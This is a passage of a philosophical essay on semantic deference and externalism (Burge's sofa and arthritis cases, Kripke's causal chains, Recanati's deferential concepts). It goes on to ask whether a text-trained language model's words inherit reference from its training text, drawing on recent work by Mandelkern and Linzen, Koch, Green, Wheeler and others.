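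The theory is bizarre, but other people can understand it. They take A to be talking about the sofas they sit on, and they know what would show him to be wrong. They could start testing his theory by sitting on a few dozen sofas. A dictionary wouldn't correct him, because he already knows what it says.

Burge then imagines a physical duplicate of A, called B, in a place where there are no sofas. The objects there that look like sofas, which Burge calls "safos", are works of art or religious artefacts, and most would collapse under a person's weight. Everyone else there knows this. B wrongly assumes that other people consider them furniture, and comes to the same doubts as A. Sawyer explains that A is wrong about sofas but right about what people say of them, and that the reverse is true of B and safos. Burge concludes that A has thoughts about sofas and B does not. This time the objects differ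 as well as the usage, so Sawyer grants that the case may support a broad externalism about the physical world rather than a specifically social one.

Burge explains how someone could coherently doubt a definition. The most competent speakers arrive at a description of what sofas are by reflecting on clear examples, and what they agree on gives the meaning of the word. But the description is also a claim about the examples, and it would be false of them if the things people have been calling sofas turned out to be different from what everyone supposed. Working out what sofas are and working out what "sofa" means are therefore parts of one inquiry. Burge writes that social practices are "often not the final arbiter" of what people think, because the agreement that fixes a communal meaning is itself open to challenge.

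Åsa Wikforss turned this idea against the arthritis case, arguing that the patient might also be right and the doctors mistaken. The imagined community could be our own in the future, after research has convinced doctors that arthritis can affect the ligaments too. The two communities would then have different theories of one disease, and the patient could have the same concept in both. Sawyer replies that this confuses what the people in the story can know with what is true in it. They may be unable to rule out that their doctors are mistaken, but Burge stipulated that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. That seems a fair defence of the thought experiment, although stipulation cannot guarantee that real doctors' definitions are correct.

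Segal doubts that A means sofa by "sofa". He suggests asking A whether a long upholstered seat, made only for sitting on, would be a sofa. If A says no, he apparently thinks something must be an artwork or a religious object to count as a sofa, and he seems to be talking about something else. If A says yes, it is more natural to read him as Burge does, as someone who uses the word for the familiar objects and has a strange theory about most of them. Burge doesn't say how A would answer, so the example works best if we assume he would say yes.

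Given that detail, deference can determine which concept a person is using without making the experts' account of it true. People who learned "sofa" from those around them have thoughts about sofas, and still would if A's tests showed that everyone else had been wrong. LINGUIST List's *Philosophy of Lang* notes that Burge, unlike Davidson, does not take anti-individualism to entail that people's beliefs are mostly true. If the tests had supported A, a perfect prediction of what the most competent speakers would say about sofas would have reproduced their mistake.

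## What a speaker must do in order to defer

Burge's patient accepted his doctor's correction at once. The man who doubted that sofas were for sitting on rejected what everyone told him about sofas, yet he still had thoughts about them. Putnam, who couldn't tell an elm from a beech, had simply picked up two words from other people. Philosophers describe all three as relying on other speakers, and they use "deference" for at least four different things:

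- a causal history, in which a speaker picked up a word from people who used it for a certain thing
- an intention to use the word for whatever those people used it for
- a standing readiness to accept correction from better-placed speakers
- epistemic deference, which means believing what better-placed people say

Epistemic deference concerns only what to believe. The other kinds of deference are supposed to help explain what a speaker's word refers to, and one can be present without another. A text-trained model, for instance, has a causal history but may have no intentions.

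### Kripke's chain

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist. That doesn't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, but they still refer to Feynman when they use his name. Other people associate a name with a description that fits someone else. They believe Peano discovered certain axioms about numbers, which Kripke had heard were really Dedekind's. When they use Peano's name, they still refer to Peano and have a false belief about him.

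Kripke's alternative is a chain of communication. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends. The name spreads from one speaker to the next, and someone who overhears it in a market can use it to refer to him. The speaker doesn't need to know the chain. Suppose a speaker learned "Cicero" from Smith, who used it for the Roman orator, but wrongly remembers learning it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Kripke holds that the speaker refers to the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain rather than on what the speaker believes about it. As Davidson's point about "elm" suggests, the chain also has to start with somebody whose use of the name doesn't depend on anyone else's.

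Sometimes a causal history seems to be all a speaker has. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, discusses an example from Mandelkern and Linzen in which Luke reads an article whose only sentence is "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. The sentence is false and Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but it is natural to say that he is wrong about Peano.

Still, Kripke did not think that every causal chain preserves reference. Someone might hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to his pet aardvark. A causal chain connects his use of the name to the emperor, but he is talking about the aardvark. The same is true of anyone who learns the aardvark's name from him. Similarly, "Santa Claus" may go back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably don't refer to the saint.

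Ostertag raises a different problem for causal history. Every sample of water contains oxygen, so whatever connects the word "water" to H2O also connects it to oxygen. That connection therefore can't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. He considers whether ordinary speakers could leave this to chemists, but chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the work they are doing. Deference alone seems unlikely to solve the problem, because it can only pass on a reference that somebody's word already has.

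### The intention to keep the reference

To exclude cases like the aardvark, Kripke added that people who learn a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Ostertag stresses that on Kripke's view these intentions, and not causation alone, link one speaker to the next.

It is less clear how demanding the requirement should be. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, asks whether speakers need a positive intention to follow earlier usage or only have to lack an intention to depart from it. He also asks whether the requirement applies when they learn the name or every time they use it. People mostly use names automatically, so he thinks requiring a positive intention each time would be too demanding. On his view, something has to secure continuity with earlier usage when a speaker first picks up a name, and in people an intention can plausibly do this.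 After that, speakers only have to not decide to use the name for something else. The original intention can be as minimal as an intention to refer to "whoever they were talking about". If it had to be about Feynman in particular, for example, speakers would already need to know who he was.

The aardvark example doesn't help to choose between these versions. The owner doesn't intend to follow earlier usage, but he also intends to depart from it. The example shows that an intention to depart can break the chain, but not that continuing the chain requires an intention to follow earlier usage.

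Kripke also doubted that his conditions were sufficient. He imagined a teacher who tells the class that George Smith was the first to square the circle, using the first name that comes to mind, which happens to be his neighbour's. The pupils may well intend to follow the teacher's usage, and a causal chain leads back to the neighbour, but it isn't clear that they now have a false belief about him. Kripke said that he was offering a better picture of reference, not a complete theory.

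### Kaplan's consumers

David Kaplan gave the intention a more limited role. In *Afterthoughts* (1989), he describes most speakers as consumers of language, who receive words with meanings already attached and must accept those meanings to use the words. Creating a word is a different activity, as when parents name a child or scientists name a discovery.

On this picture, a speaker's intention determines which word the speaker is using, and the word determines what the speaker refers to. The aardvark's owner has created a new name that sounds like the emperor's. Two people called Alfred likewise have different names with the same spelling.

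An example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, fits this picture well. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window. Everyone else can see what it is, but she takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, even though the sentence would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. Kaplan could say that English has two words spelled "bat" and that Sita used the one for the animal.

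In another version, Sita overhears the sentence and doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant. When somebody asks her later, she says "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window". According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the earlier speaker's intention determines what she has reported, and she may not know what she has reported. On Kaplan's picture, she can repeat the word she heard without knowing which of the two words "bat" it was.

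### Recanati's operator

François Recanati tried to describe what goes on in the mind of someone like this. In *Can We Believe What We Do Not Understand?* (1997), he discusses a pupil who hears her teacher say "Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches". She believes it, although she has no idea what a synecdoche is. (It is a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, as when "hands" means workers.) Recanati calls the concept she uses deferential, and represents it with an operator, $R_x$, which he applies to the word she doesn't understand:

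$$\text{Cicero's prose is full of } R_x(\text{synecdoches})$$

Here $x$ is the person or community the pupil tacitly relies on, in this case her teacher. The operator works according to a simple rule:

$$\text{content of } R_x(w) = \text{the content that } w \text{ has for } x$$

The teacher uses "synecdoches" for certain figures of speech, so the pupil believes that Cicero's prose is full of those figures. Whether her belief is true depends on Cicero's prose.

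Recanati relies on Kaplan's distinction between content and character. Character is the rule that determines the content in a given situation. The word "I" has the same character for everyone but refers to a different person depending on who is speaking. The pupil and the teacher have beliefs with the same content, but they arrive at it by different rules, and only the pupil's rule involves another person's usage.

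This weakens the metalinguistic reading of Burge's case. The pupil's belief depends on what her teacher means by a word, but it doesn't follow that she believes something about her teacher or the word. When someone says "I am hungry", the content depends on who is speaking, but the remark is about hunger, not speech.

Recanati's account needs a way to determine who $x$ is. If $x$ were whoever the pupil thinks she learned the word from, a faulty memory could give her thought the wrong content, as in the example of Cicero and the German spy. It seems better to let her actual source determine $x$, but then the content of her thought depends in large part on the causal history. The operator also suits the pupil better than it suits Burge's patient, who thinks he understands "arthritis" and has no sense of relying on anyone.

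### How Madagascar changed places

Evans (1973), in *The Causal Theory of Names*, tested the chain picture with a name whose reference changed although its users meant to keep it. In the version that Kripke reports, "Madagascar" was originally a local name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo applied it to the island it names today, thinking he was following local usage. *Proper name change* explains that this is a problem for Kripke because a chain of speakers connects us to Polo and Polo to the mainland, so on his picture the name should still refer to part of the mainland.

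*Madagascar revisited* (2014) suggests that the decisive shift in what "Madagascar" refers to came in the sixteenth century, long after Polo's death. But the objection requires only that the reference changed without anyone intending it to.

Kripke replied in the addenda to *Naming and Necessity* that the name had become so widely used for the island that people's present intention to refer to the island overrides the older intention to follow local usage. He left the details for further work, and they are hard to supply. Suppose someone sees Jones in the distance, mistakes him for Smith and says "Smith is raking the leaves". The speaker wants to talk about the man he sees, but "Smith" is still Smith's name. One such mistake doesn't change what a name refers to, but it apparently can if many people make it over a long period.

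As Koch summarises it, Evans's own solution is that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information speakers associate with it. On this account, "Madagascar" came to refer to the island once most of what people associated with the name came from there. Michael Devitt similarly proposed that later contact with a thing, as well as the original naming, can ground a name in it. Michaelson (2022) also defends a causal theory against Evans. According to Koch, he does so by letting a name's reference at one time depend partly on later events.

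Some philosophers, including Jessica Pepp, reject the chain picture altogether. Devitt (2025) replies to Pepp in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*. But even those who keep the picture have to accept that a speaker can intend to preserve a word's reference and fail.

### Readiness to accept correction

Burge's patient may never have intended to follow any particular person's usage, but he is disposed to give way when his doctor corrects him. Reference does not seem to require even this readiness. In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch (2024) imagine people who refuse to defer to experts because they see experts as part of a system of repression, and others who are willing to defer but trust religious gurus over doctors. Both groups can still use "arthritis" to refer to arthritis. Some words, such as "tall", also have no experts to defer to.

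It is also hard to say who the better-placed speakers are. A leading specialist who speaks only Mandarin knows a great deal about the disease but has never used the English word "arthritis". A linguist may know all about the word but be as confused about the disease as anyone. An English-speaking doctor seems a better choice, but Cappelen and Deutsch point out that even a world expert could have a gap in her English and apply the word too widely. If we say the relevant experts are those who use the word correctly, we can't also say that their usage determines which uses are correct.

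### Reference without deference

Cappelen and Deutsch go further and deny that reference requires any attitude of deference, whether to experts or to the community. They note that the word "deference" doesn't occur in Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* or Burge's *Individualism and the mental*. In Burge's argument, the word "arthritis" has a different meaning in the imagined community, and they think his conclusion depends only on this difference. Burge did appeal to people's responsibility to communal practice, but that responsibility can be a good reason for taking the patient at his word even if not every speaker must have it.

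Cappelen and Deutsch's main example against Kripke is Alfred the Anarchist. Alfred asks his neighbour about the noise at night, and the neighbour says it is their new baby, Alpha. Alfred has read Kripke and has trained himself never to form the intention Kripke requires. He says that he means what he wants to mean. But when he says he wishes Alpha wouldn't scream so much, he seems to be talking about the baby. If someone suggests that Alfred defers in his behaviour, Cappelen and Deutsch reply that he would avoid any behaviour that was supposed to count as deference.

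The example is an imperfect test because Alfred hears the baby every night, so he has a way of thinking about her that doesn't depend on her name. He may also want to talk about the child his neighbour mentioned, which is close to the intention he claims not to have. A better test would be an anarchist who had heard of Feynman only in the market. He would still seem to be talking about Feynman, but that judgement is less obvious.

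Cappelen and Deutsch can also account for the aardvark. They allow that a decision to rename something may sometimes change what a name refers to, but this doesn't mean people who make no such decision need an intention to preserve reference. Koch says something similar about later uses of a name. Cappelen and Deutsch still disagree with Koch about the moment of learning, when Koch thinks something has to secure continuity.

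### Meaning the same and believing otherwise

Cappelen and Deutsch describe semantic deference as wanting a word to refer to whatever the experts use it to refer to, and epistemic deference as giving high credence to what the experts say about that thing. A patient discussing a knee injury can defer in the first way without the second, by using a medical term to refer to whatever doctors refer to while doubting what the doctors say about it.

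A woman tells her doctor that the arthritis in her knee is back. The doctor says the joint isn't inflamed and the pain comes from torn cartilage. "By 'arthritis' I mean the same disease you do," she replies, "but I think you're wrong about my knee." She defers to the doctor about the word but not about the diagnosis. Then the doctor shows her a scan. "All right, I believe you about the cartilage," she says. "But my family calls any sore joint arthritis, and that's how I'm going to use the word." Now she accepts the diagnosis but no longer defers about the word.

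When she and the doctor meant the same thing by "arthritis", they disagreed about her knee. If she now says "I have arthritis" in her family's sense, she no longer contradicts the doctor. Cappelen and Deutsch would add that her announcement doesn't change what "arthritis" means in English, since speakers can't make "dog" mean cat just by wanting to. In Burge's story the two kinds of deference are harder to separate, because the doctor corrects the patient about the disease and the word at the same time.

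Expert opinion can also give the wrong referent. Kripke imagines that the logician Kurt Gödel stole the proof of his incompleteness theorem from a man called Schmidt. In the addenda he considers a layman who resolves to use "Gödel" for whoever the experts credit with the theorem. If the experts have discovered the theft, the layman's "Gödel" refers to Schmidt, and his claim that Gödel proved the theorem is true. But he seems to have a false belief about Gödel.

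| Notion | What it requires | Human cases it gets right | Human cases that cause trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal history | Picking up a word from people who used it for the thing | Feynman in the market, Luke on Peano, Alfred on Alpha | The aardvark, Madagascar |
| Intention to keep the reference | Meaning to use the word for whatever earlier speakers used it for | Feynman in the market, the aardvark | Madagascar, George Smith, perhaps Alfred |
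| Readiness to accept correction | Being disposed to give way to better-placed speakers | Burge's patient | People who refuse to defer to experts or trust the wrong ones |
| Epistemic deference | Believing what better-placed people say about the thing | The woman's change of mind about her knee | The layman on Gödel, if it is supposed to fix reference |

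## Whether a model's words inherit reference from its training text

A text-trained model learned the word "arthritis" from people who used it for a disease, so its use of the word is linked to theirs by the kind of causal chain Kripke described. Philosophers disagree about whether this link is enough for the model's word to inherit reference, that is, to refer to the disease because the same word did so in the training text. If it isn't, "arthritis" in a chatbot's answer only looks like a word for a disease, and readers make the connection to the disease themselves.

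### The octopus and the ant

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known sceptical example in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). As Koch retells it, a superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people who live on land. It learns to imitate their use of the word "coconut" perfectly, but it has never been on land and can't connect their words to the things they describe. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, and that a language model can't learn meanings from statistics about words either.

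Bender and Koller's conclusion about the octopus concerns whether it knows what words mean. Putnam couldn't tell elms from beeches but still referred to elms when he used the word "elm", so the octopus might be similarly ignorant and still produce a word that refers to coconuts. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller mainly argue that a system can't learn how words relate to things from text alone, and don't directly consider whether such a system could produce meaningful language.

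Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) is awkward for anyone who uses his work to argue that a model's words refer. He imagines an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam says that the ant, which has never seen Churchill, hasn't depicted him. He then describes a machine that converses well enough to pass for a person but cannot sense or act on things. It can chat about apples, but it couldn't recognise one or pick one up. Putnam denies that it refers to apples. He considers the reply that its designers had seen apples and would have written a different program if there had never been any. He thinks this link is too weak, because the machine would go on talking in the same way if every apple vanished.

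This seems too strict as a test for single words. If disease killed every elm, someone who had moved to a remote island would also go on talking in the same way, and would still be talking about elms. Putnam's point is more plausible as a claim about all of the machine's words at once. The islander has lost touch with elms but still deals with water, bread and other people, whereas the machine doesn't deal with anything it talks about. The same is true of a text-trained model, so anyone who holds that its words refer has to show that a link through other people's words can be enough on its own.

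### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen adapt the ant for this purpose. At a picnic, some ants wander into a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment a text message with the same sentence arrives from Luke, whose only information about Peano is that one false claim. The ants have said nothing, while Luke has said something false about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model that produces the sentence is more like the ants or more like Luke. Their argument that it could be like Luke has four premises:

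1. A speaker can use a word to refer to something without having met it, knowing much about it or being able to recognise it.
2. In such cases, the word's history in a community of speakers connects it to the thing.
3. A model's training text consists of words with histories of this kind.
4. The model's own use of a word continues that history in the right way.

Luke's case supports the first premise, because his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Someone might object that Luke can at least infer that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", but Mandelkern and Linzen borrow a reply from Kripke. Suppose people at the time called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel", and later writers gave them the names we use. Luke would then be wrong about that too, but he would still refer to Peano.

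The second premise explains the difference between Luke and the ants. A chain of earlier uses leads from Peano to Luke's message but not to the pattern in the sand.

Mandelkern and Linzen use the third premise to answer the sceptic who says that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that the shape of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. They agree about the shape, but reply that the strings in the training text also have histories, which can fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to those histories. Luke doesn't know the history of his word either, and wrongly assumes that it leads back to whoever proved incompleteness.

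Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have established the fourth premise. In their preprint, they ask whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. In the published version, they ask a little more broadly whether the model's use goes back to him through the right kind of chain. In both, they offer as evidence that chatbots talk and interact in fairly ordinary ways, and they say this isn't decisive. It is weak evidence in this dispute, since Putnam denied that his machine refers even though it also talks in an ordinary way.

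They also consider whether belonging to a community requires drawing the usual inferences from a word, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Putnam's minimum requirement for "elm" was of this kind. But a text-trained model is best placed to learn connections between words, so this requirement is unlikely to exclude it.

### Izzy and his screen

To make the fourth premise more plausible, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually becomes a competent user and writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his second message is about Peano.

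If that is right, Izzy is a counterexample to the idea that a speaker's words refer only if the speaker has some sensory contact with the world. He is in much the same position as the octopus, and he has little more to do with apples than Putnam's machine has. But Izzy is also a human being who wants to get out, and he presumably has intentions when he writes, including to use words as his correspondents do. The example therefore shows that isolation alone needn't prevent reference. The rest of the debate is mostly about whether a system as isolated as Izzy, but without his mind, would refer, which the example can't settle.

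### The objection from intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs are meaningless because a string of words has a literal meaning only if whoever produced it had certain intentions, and models lack them. They accept that Luke can refer to Peano despite his ignorance, but, like Kripke, they hold that a word's history is not enough unless the speaker also intends to follow it.

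Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise partly with words that have several established uses. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may mean footwear, as a Canadian would, or the luggage space of a car, as a British speaker might. Her intention settles which variety of English she is speaking, but only within limits, because in Toronto she has no reason to expect anyone to understand her in the British way. They extend the point to any series of sounds or marks, since each could have a different meaning under different conventions. They think only a speaker's attitudes can tie a particular use to one set of conventions.

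Mandelkern and Linzen reply by distinguishing thick intentions from thin ones. A speaker with a thick intention means to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, so Luke's message would be about Gödel. A speaker with a thin intention means only to use the word in line with its history in her community. Even a thin intention can't require explicit thoughts about communities and reference, since young children refer to things without them. It may require an implicit sense of belonging to a community and going along with it, which Luke has and ants lack. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have this sense, but they warn against asking more of models than of children.

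Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit. In their account, Sita has one concept for the flying mammal and another for the sports equipment. She counts as intending to talk about the mammal if a thought containing the first concept explains why she says "bat". They give several reasons to think that nothing inside a model plays this role.

A model starts with a single vector for "bat" whichever meaning is intended, but the vector changes as it passes through the layers. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Coenen and colleagues (2019) on an early model, BERT, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters for its different senses. So the single starting vector is no reason to think a model couldn't have intentions, though the clusters don't show that BERT had them.

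Another reason is that the same kind of network can be trained on images, brain scans or proteins, so nothing in it indicates that its vectors stand for language. But externalists never expected the inside of a system to show what its words refer to, and nothing in Luke's head shows that his word goes back to Peano either.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are more persuasive when they compare how a person and a model answer a question. In their example, someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in Queens, to New York University. She understands the names, remembers which train stops near the university, and tells the person what she believes. They argue that a model that gives the same answer has no memories of Jackson Heights or of trains, only information about which tokens tend to occur together. If it has any implicit intention, it is to predict the next token.

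That would be a serious difference, but describing the training can't establish it. Training rewards good predictions but doesn't specify what the network computes to make them. A record of which trains stop where would help it predict text about New York. We would need experiments on a particular network's internal states to find out whether it contains such a record and uses it when it answers.

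Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why the outputs seem meaningful. On their account, readers pretend, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote the outputs, and so give them "ersatz meaning". If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers take the word to be about the animal because that makes the answer useful. People can learn a lot this way. A drawback of the view is that a chatbot that produces "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" hasn't, strictly speaking, made a false statement, because it hasn't made any statement.

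According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that philosophers have modelled reference too closely on human beings. Cappelen and Dever hold that a system can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training, even if it has no attitudes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that few effects represent their causes. Smoke, for example, doesn't refer to fire. A defender of inherited reference therefore has to explain what is special about the causal route from the training text to the output.

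### Design instead of intention

Koch answers that the model was built to continue the way people use words. He assumes that models have no mental states, and so no intentions, but argues that the names they produce refer anyway. People need an intention to keep to earlier usage because they are free to depart from it, as the aardvark's owner did. A model isn't free in this way because its training makes it use names as they are used in the training text, so its design keeps it to earlier usage without an intention. Koch adds that this depends on how engineers happen to build these systems. They could also train a model to depart from human usage, and the argument wouldn't apply to it.

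He thinks the argument also covers words for kinds of things, which would include "elm". A chatbot could also pick up a name from a user's message, though only for that conversation if the developer doesn't train on the message.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green agrees with Koch that a model's words refer but rejects his explanation. Koch wrote that models are built to apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Green objects that people probably don't learn words by computing vectors from statistics, and that they use words to do things a model can't, such as pointing out that a beach ball in front of them is red, or perhaps apologising.

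In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was talking about what models are built to do, which is to imitate human usage, and not about the mechanism. He adds that a person who can't apologise can still refer to people by name, and that the point of Kripke's account is that a speaker needn't be able to recognise the person named. This answers both objections fairly well. A theory that lets Luke refer to Peano can't reasonably require a model to see beach balls in order to refer to them.

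### Words spoken without understanding

Green's own explanation uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's concept of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language, with some sensitivity to their grammar, whether or not the speaker knows what they mean. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. The sentence means that the dog barks, and listeners who know Swahili can judge whether it is true even though he can't. Dust that settles on the floor in the shape of the same letters doesn't form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern.

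Models are good at grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their normal meanings. He thinks many sceptics wrongly infer from the fact that a model doesn't mean anything by its words that the words themselves mean nothing. His explanation also covers words like "and" and "every", which don't name anything and so lack the kind of history that names have.

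Koch objects that phatic acts require intentions too. Austin described the speaker as uttering words "as belonging to" a vocabulary. If an English speaker's cough sounds exactly like "go", the speaker hasn't said the word, because they didn't intend to. So a model without intentions can't perform a phatic act either.

This objection is hard to reconcile with Koch's own argument. If a model's design can replace the intention Kripke required, Green can say it also replaces the one Austin required. Unlike a cough that happens to sound like an English word, the English sentences produced by a model trained on English aren't accidental.

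Koch's other objection is more damaging. Suppose he makes up a name, "Buguhajorishka", and somewhere there happens to be a person called that. Koch is good at English grammar, but he hasn't referred to that person. So grammar can't be what connects a name to its bearer. Green could answer that Koch didn't utter the name as a word from anyone's vocabulary. But to explain what would make it one, Green would probably have to mention where Koch got it, and he hoped to do without that history.

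The example also limits what Koch can claim for models. A model builds names from tokens, so it can produce a name that never appeared in its training text. If a real person has that name, the model's design doesn't make the name refer to that person. With "Peano", the model tends to produce those tokens in that order because people wrote about Peano, so its output can continue their use of the name.

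### The designers' purpose

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, accepts that a model's sentences can be true or false but denies that the model joins a chain of communication. He thinks Koch misunderstands training. The model processes people's posts only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about anything. Wheeler compares this to counting how often "and" appears in books of philosophy, where what Kant or Ayer meant doesn't affect the count.

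Wheeler thinks that the model's outputs have meaning because of what its designers intended. He borrows Ruth Millikan's idea of a proper function, which is what a thing is supposed to do, whether or not it succeeds. An artefact can get its proper function from its maker's purpose. A thermostat has no intentions, but when it gives the temperature as 70.3 degrees, it displays something true or false because its makers designed it to show the temperature. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's designers likewise built it to answer questions with true sentences. He adds that the human origin of the training text matters. If a copy of the model formed by accident, without training on human writing, its sentences would not be true.

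Wheeler supports his account of training partly with ChatGPT's answers about how it works. The output included a statement that such answers reproduce public documentation and aren't based on any inner access, so they add little to the documentation. The comparison with counting is also unfair to Koch, because a model's training preserves a great deal about how people use "Peano", whereas a count of "and" discards everything about how the other words behave.

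A simple text-trained model is built to predict what people write, and much of what people write is false. Developers introduce the aim of producing true answers mainly when they turn the model into a chatbot, so Wheeler's explanation suits ChatGPT better than the simple text-trained model.

Wheeler also says that a model treats names more or less as descriptions. If so, and if everything a model had read about "Peano" fitted Gödel, its "Peano" would refer to Gödel, unlike Luke's. Wheeler can avoid this result by saying that the designers meant the model to use names as English speakers do, but then earlier speakers' usage again determines whom the name refers to.

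| | What connects "Peano" to Peano | The premise they reject |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The word's history, perhaps with a thin intention | That reference requires experience or knowledge of the thing |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | The word's history, but only with an intention to follow it | That the history alone is enough |
| Koch | The word's history, which the model's design continues | That only an intention can continue it |
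| Green | The word's ordinary meaning in English | That the model must have a communicative intention or join a causal chain |
| Wheeler | The designers' purpose | That the model joins a chain of communication |

### Photocopies and new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the observation that the words on a photocopy mean something even though the photocopier has no intentions. They examine a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

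When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet directly. Lederman and Mahowald call this basic reference, a term they reserve for words that come directly from an agent. The same word in a printed copy of the biography refers derivatively, because of its causal connection to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise the copying, so if a page blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

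Unlike a photocopier, models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach this through simpler machines, such as one that picks single words at random from its training text and prints them in a row. Each word refers or has meaning derivatively, as on a photocopy, but the row is usually gibberish. Even if it happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they hold that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together only by chance.

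A second machine takes a sentence and replaces each name with another name from its training text. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, even if nobody has thought of it before. The words come from earlier texts, and the structure that joins them comes from the original sentence. A new sentence can therefore have derivative meaning if the machine carries over the right feature of its source as well as the words.

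Lederman and Mahowald suggest that this feature is intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Grammaticality can't be the feature, since many grammatical sentences are nonsense. As a rough test of whether a model is sensitive to such a feature, they ask whether it would reliably produce text with the feature if its training text had it, and text without the feature if its training text lacked it. A modern model plausibly passes, because one trained on jumbled words would produce jumbled words.

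Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree that a model's words inherit reference from its training text. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and statistics as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have exactly the same weights and outputs. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. But the strings in their example stay the same, so an English reader could still understand them by English conventions. Only their meaning in the community that wrote them has changed. An externalist would expect the weights to stay the same despite this change, just as a speaker's inner life stays the same when H2O is swapped for XYZ.

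They also argue that a copy has meaning only if the copying preserves the original meaning. If someone copies a book by hand and makes enough mistakes, the copy no longer means what the original meant. This condition is fair, but it is harder to meet for a model that recombines words from thousands of texts than for a photocopier. The case of the machine that swaps names suggests that some recombination preserves meaning, but it doesn't show how much recombination is possible before meaning is lost.

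### A new name for a new poem

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem that copying can't solve, which is that models can make up new names for new things. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for two short poems about winter and a made-up name for each. It writes the poems, calls them "Velquin" and "Ostrab", neither of which occurs in the training text, and adds that Velquin is the sadder of the two.

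The last remark seems to be about a particular poem. The word "sadder" can get its meaning from earlier texts, but "Velquin" can't get its reference from them, because nobody had used the name and the poem didn't exist yet. A machine that printed "Velquin" at random would not have referred to the poem.

A defender of bibliotechnism might say that the user makes the name refer by accepting it. That explains how the name refers once the user has read the answer and starts talking about Velquin. But the chatbot used the name before anyone read its remark, so the defender would have to say that the remark wasn't yet about the poem. This is possible but strange, since the user needn't do anything except read the remark.

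Another suggestion is that the chatbot introduced the name with a description, such as "the first poem", whose words do have inherited meanings. Koch thinks models could in principle introduce names this way. However, naming is an act, and a photocopier that reproduces the words "I name this ship the Aurora" doesn't name a ship. Someone who says that a model is only a more elaborate photocopier has to explain why its words can name a poem when the photocopier's words can't name a ship. They might reply that the model has inherited the general practice of naming as well as particular names, but that makes it much less like a library.

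The problem disappears if the chatbot intended "Velquin" to refer to the first poem. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism, a view they trace to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, can allow that it had this intention. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. The system needn't be conscious or intelligent, and its intentions needn't each correspond to a particular part of it.

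In the example, the user could ask for the second line of Velquin, then for Ostrab with a happier ending, and later ask which poem mentions snow. If the chatbot keeps the two poems apart throughout, we can explain its answers well by supposing that it intends each name to refer to one poem. For an interpretationist, having that intention consists in being well explained in this way. The chatbot would then be an agent whose new names have basic reference, and it might also meet Kripke's condition for names it learned from others.

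The solution depends on interpretationism, and Lederman and Mahowald argue only that it follows if that view is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject interpretationism because they think an intention depends on what goes on inside the speaker. Another possible explanation of the same behaviour is that the model is continuing a text in which a helpful assistant has named two poems, much as a novelist can keep track of what a character calls things. An interpretationist would need a reason to attribute the intention to the model rather than to a character it is simulating.

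### Words, speakers and internal states

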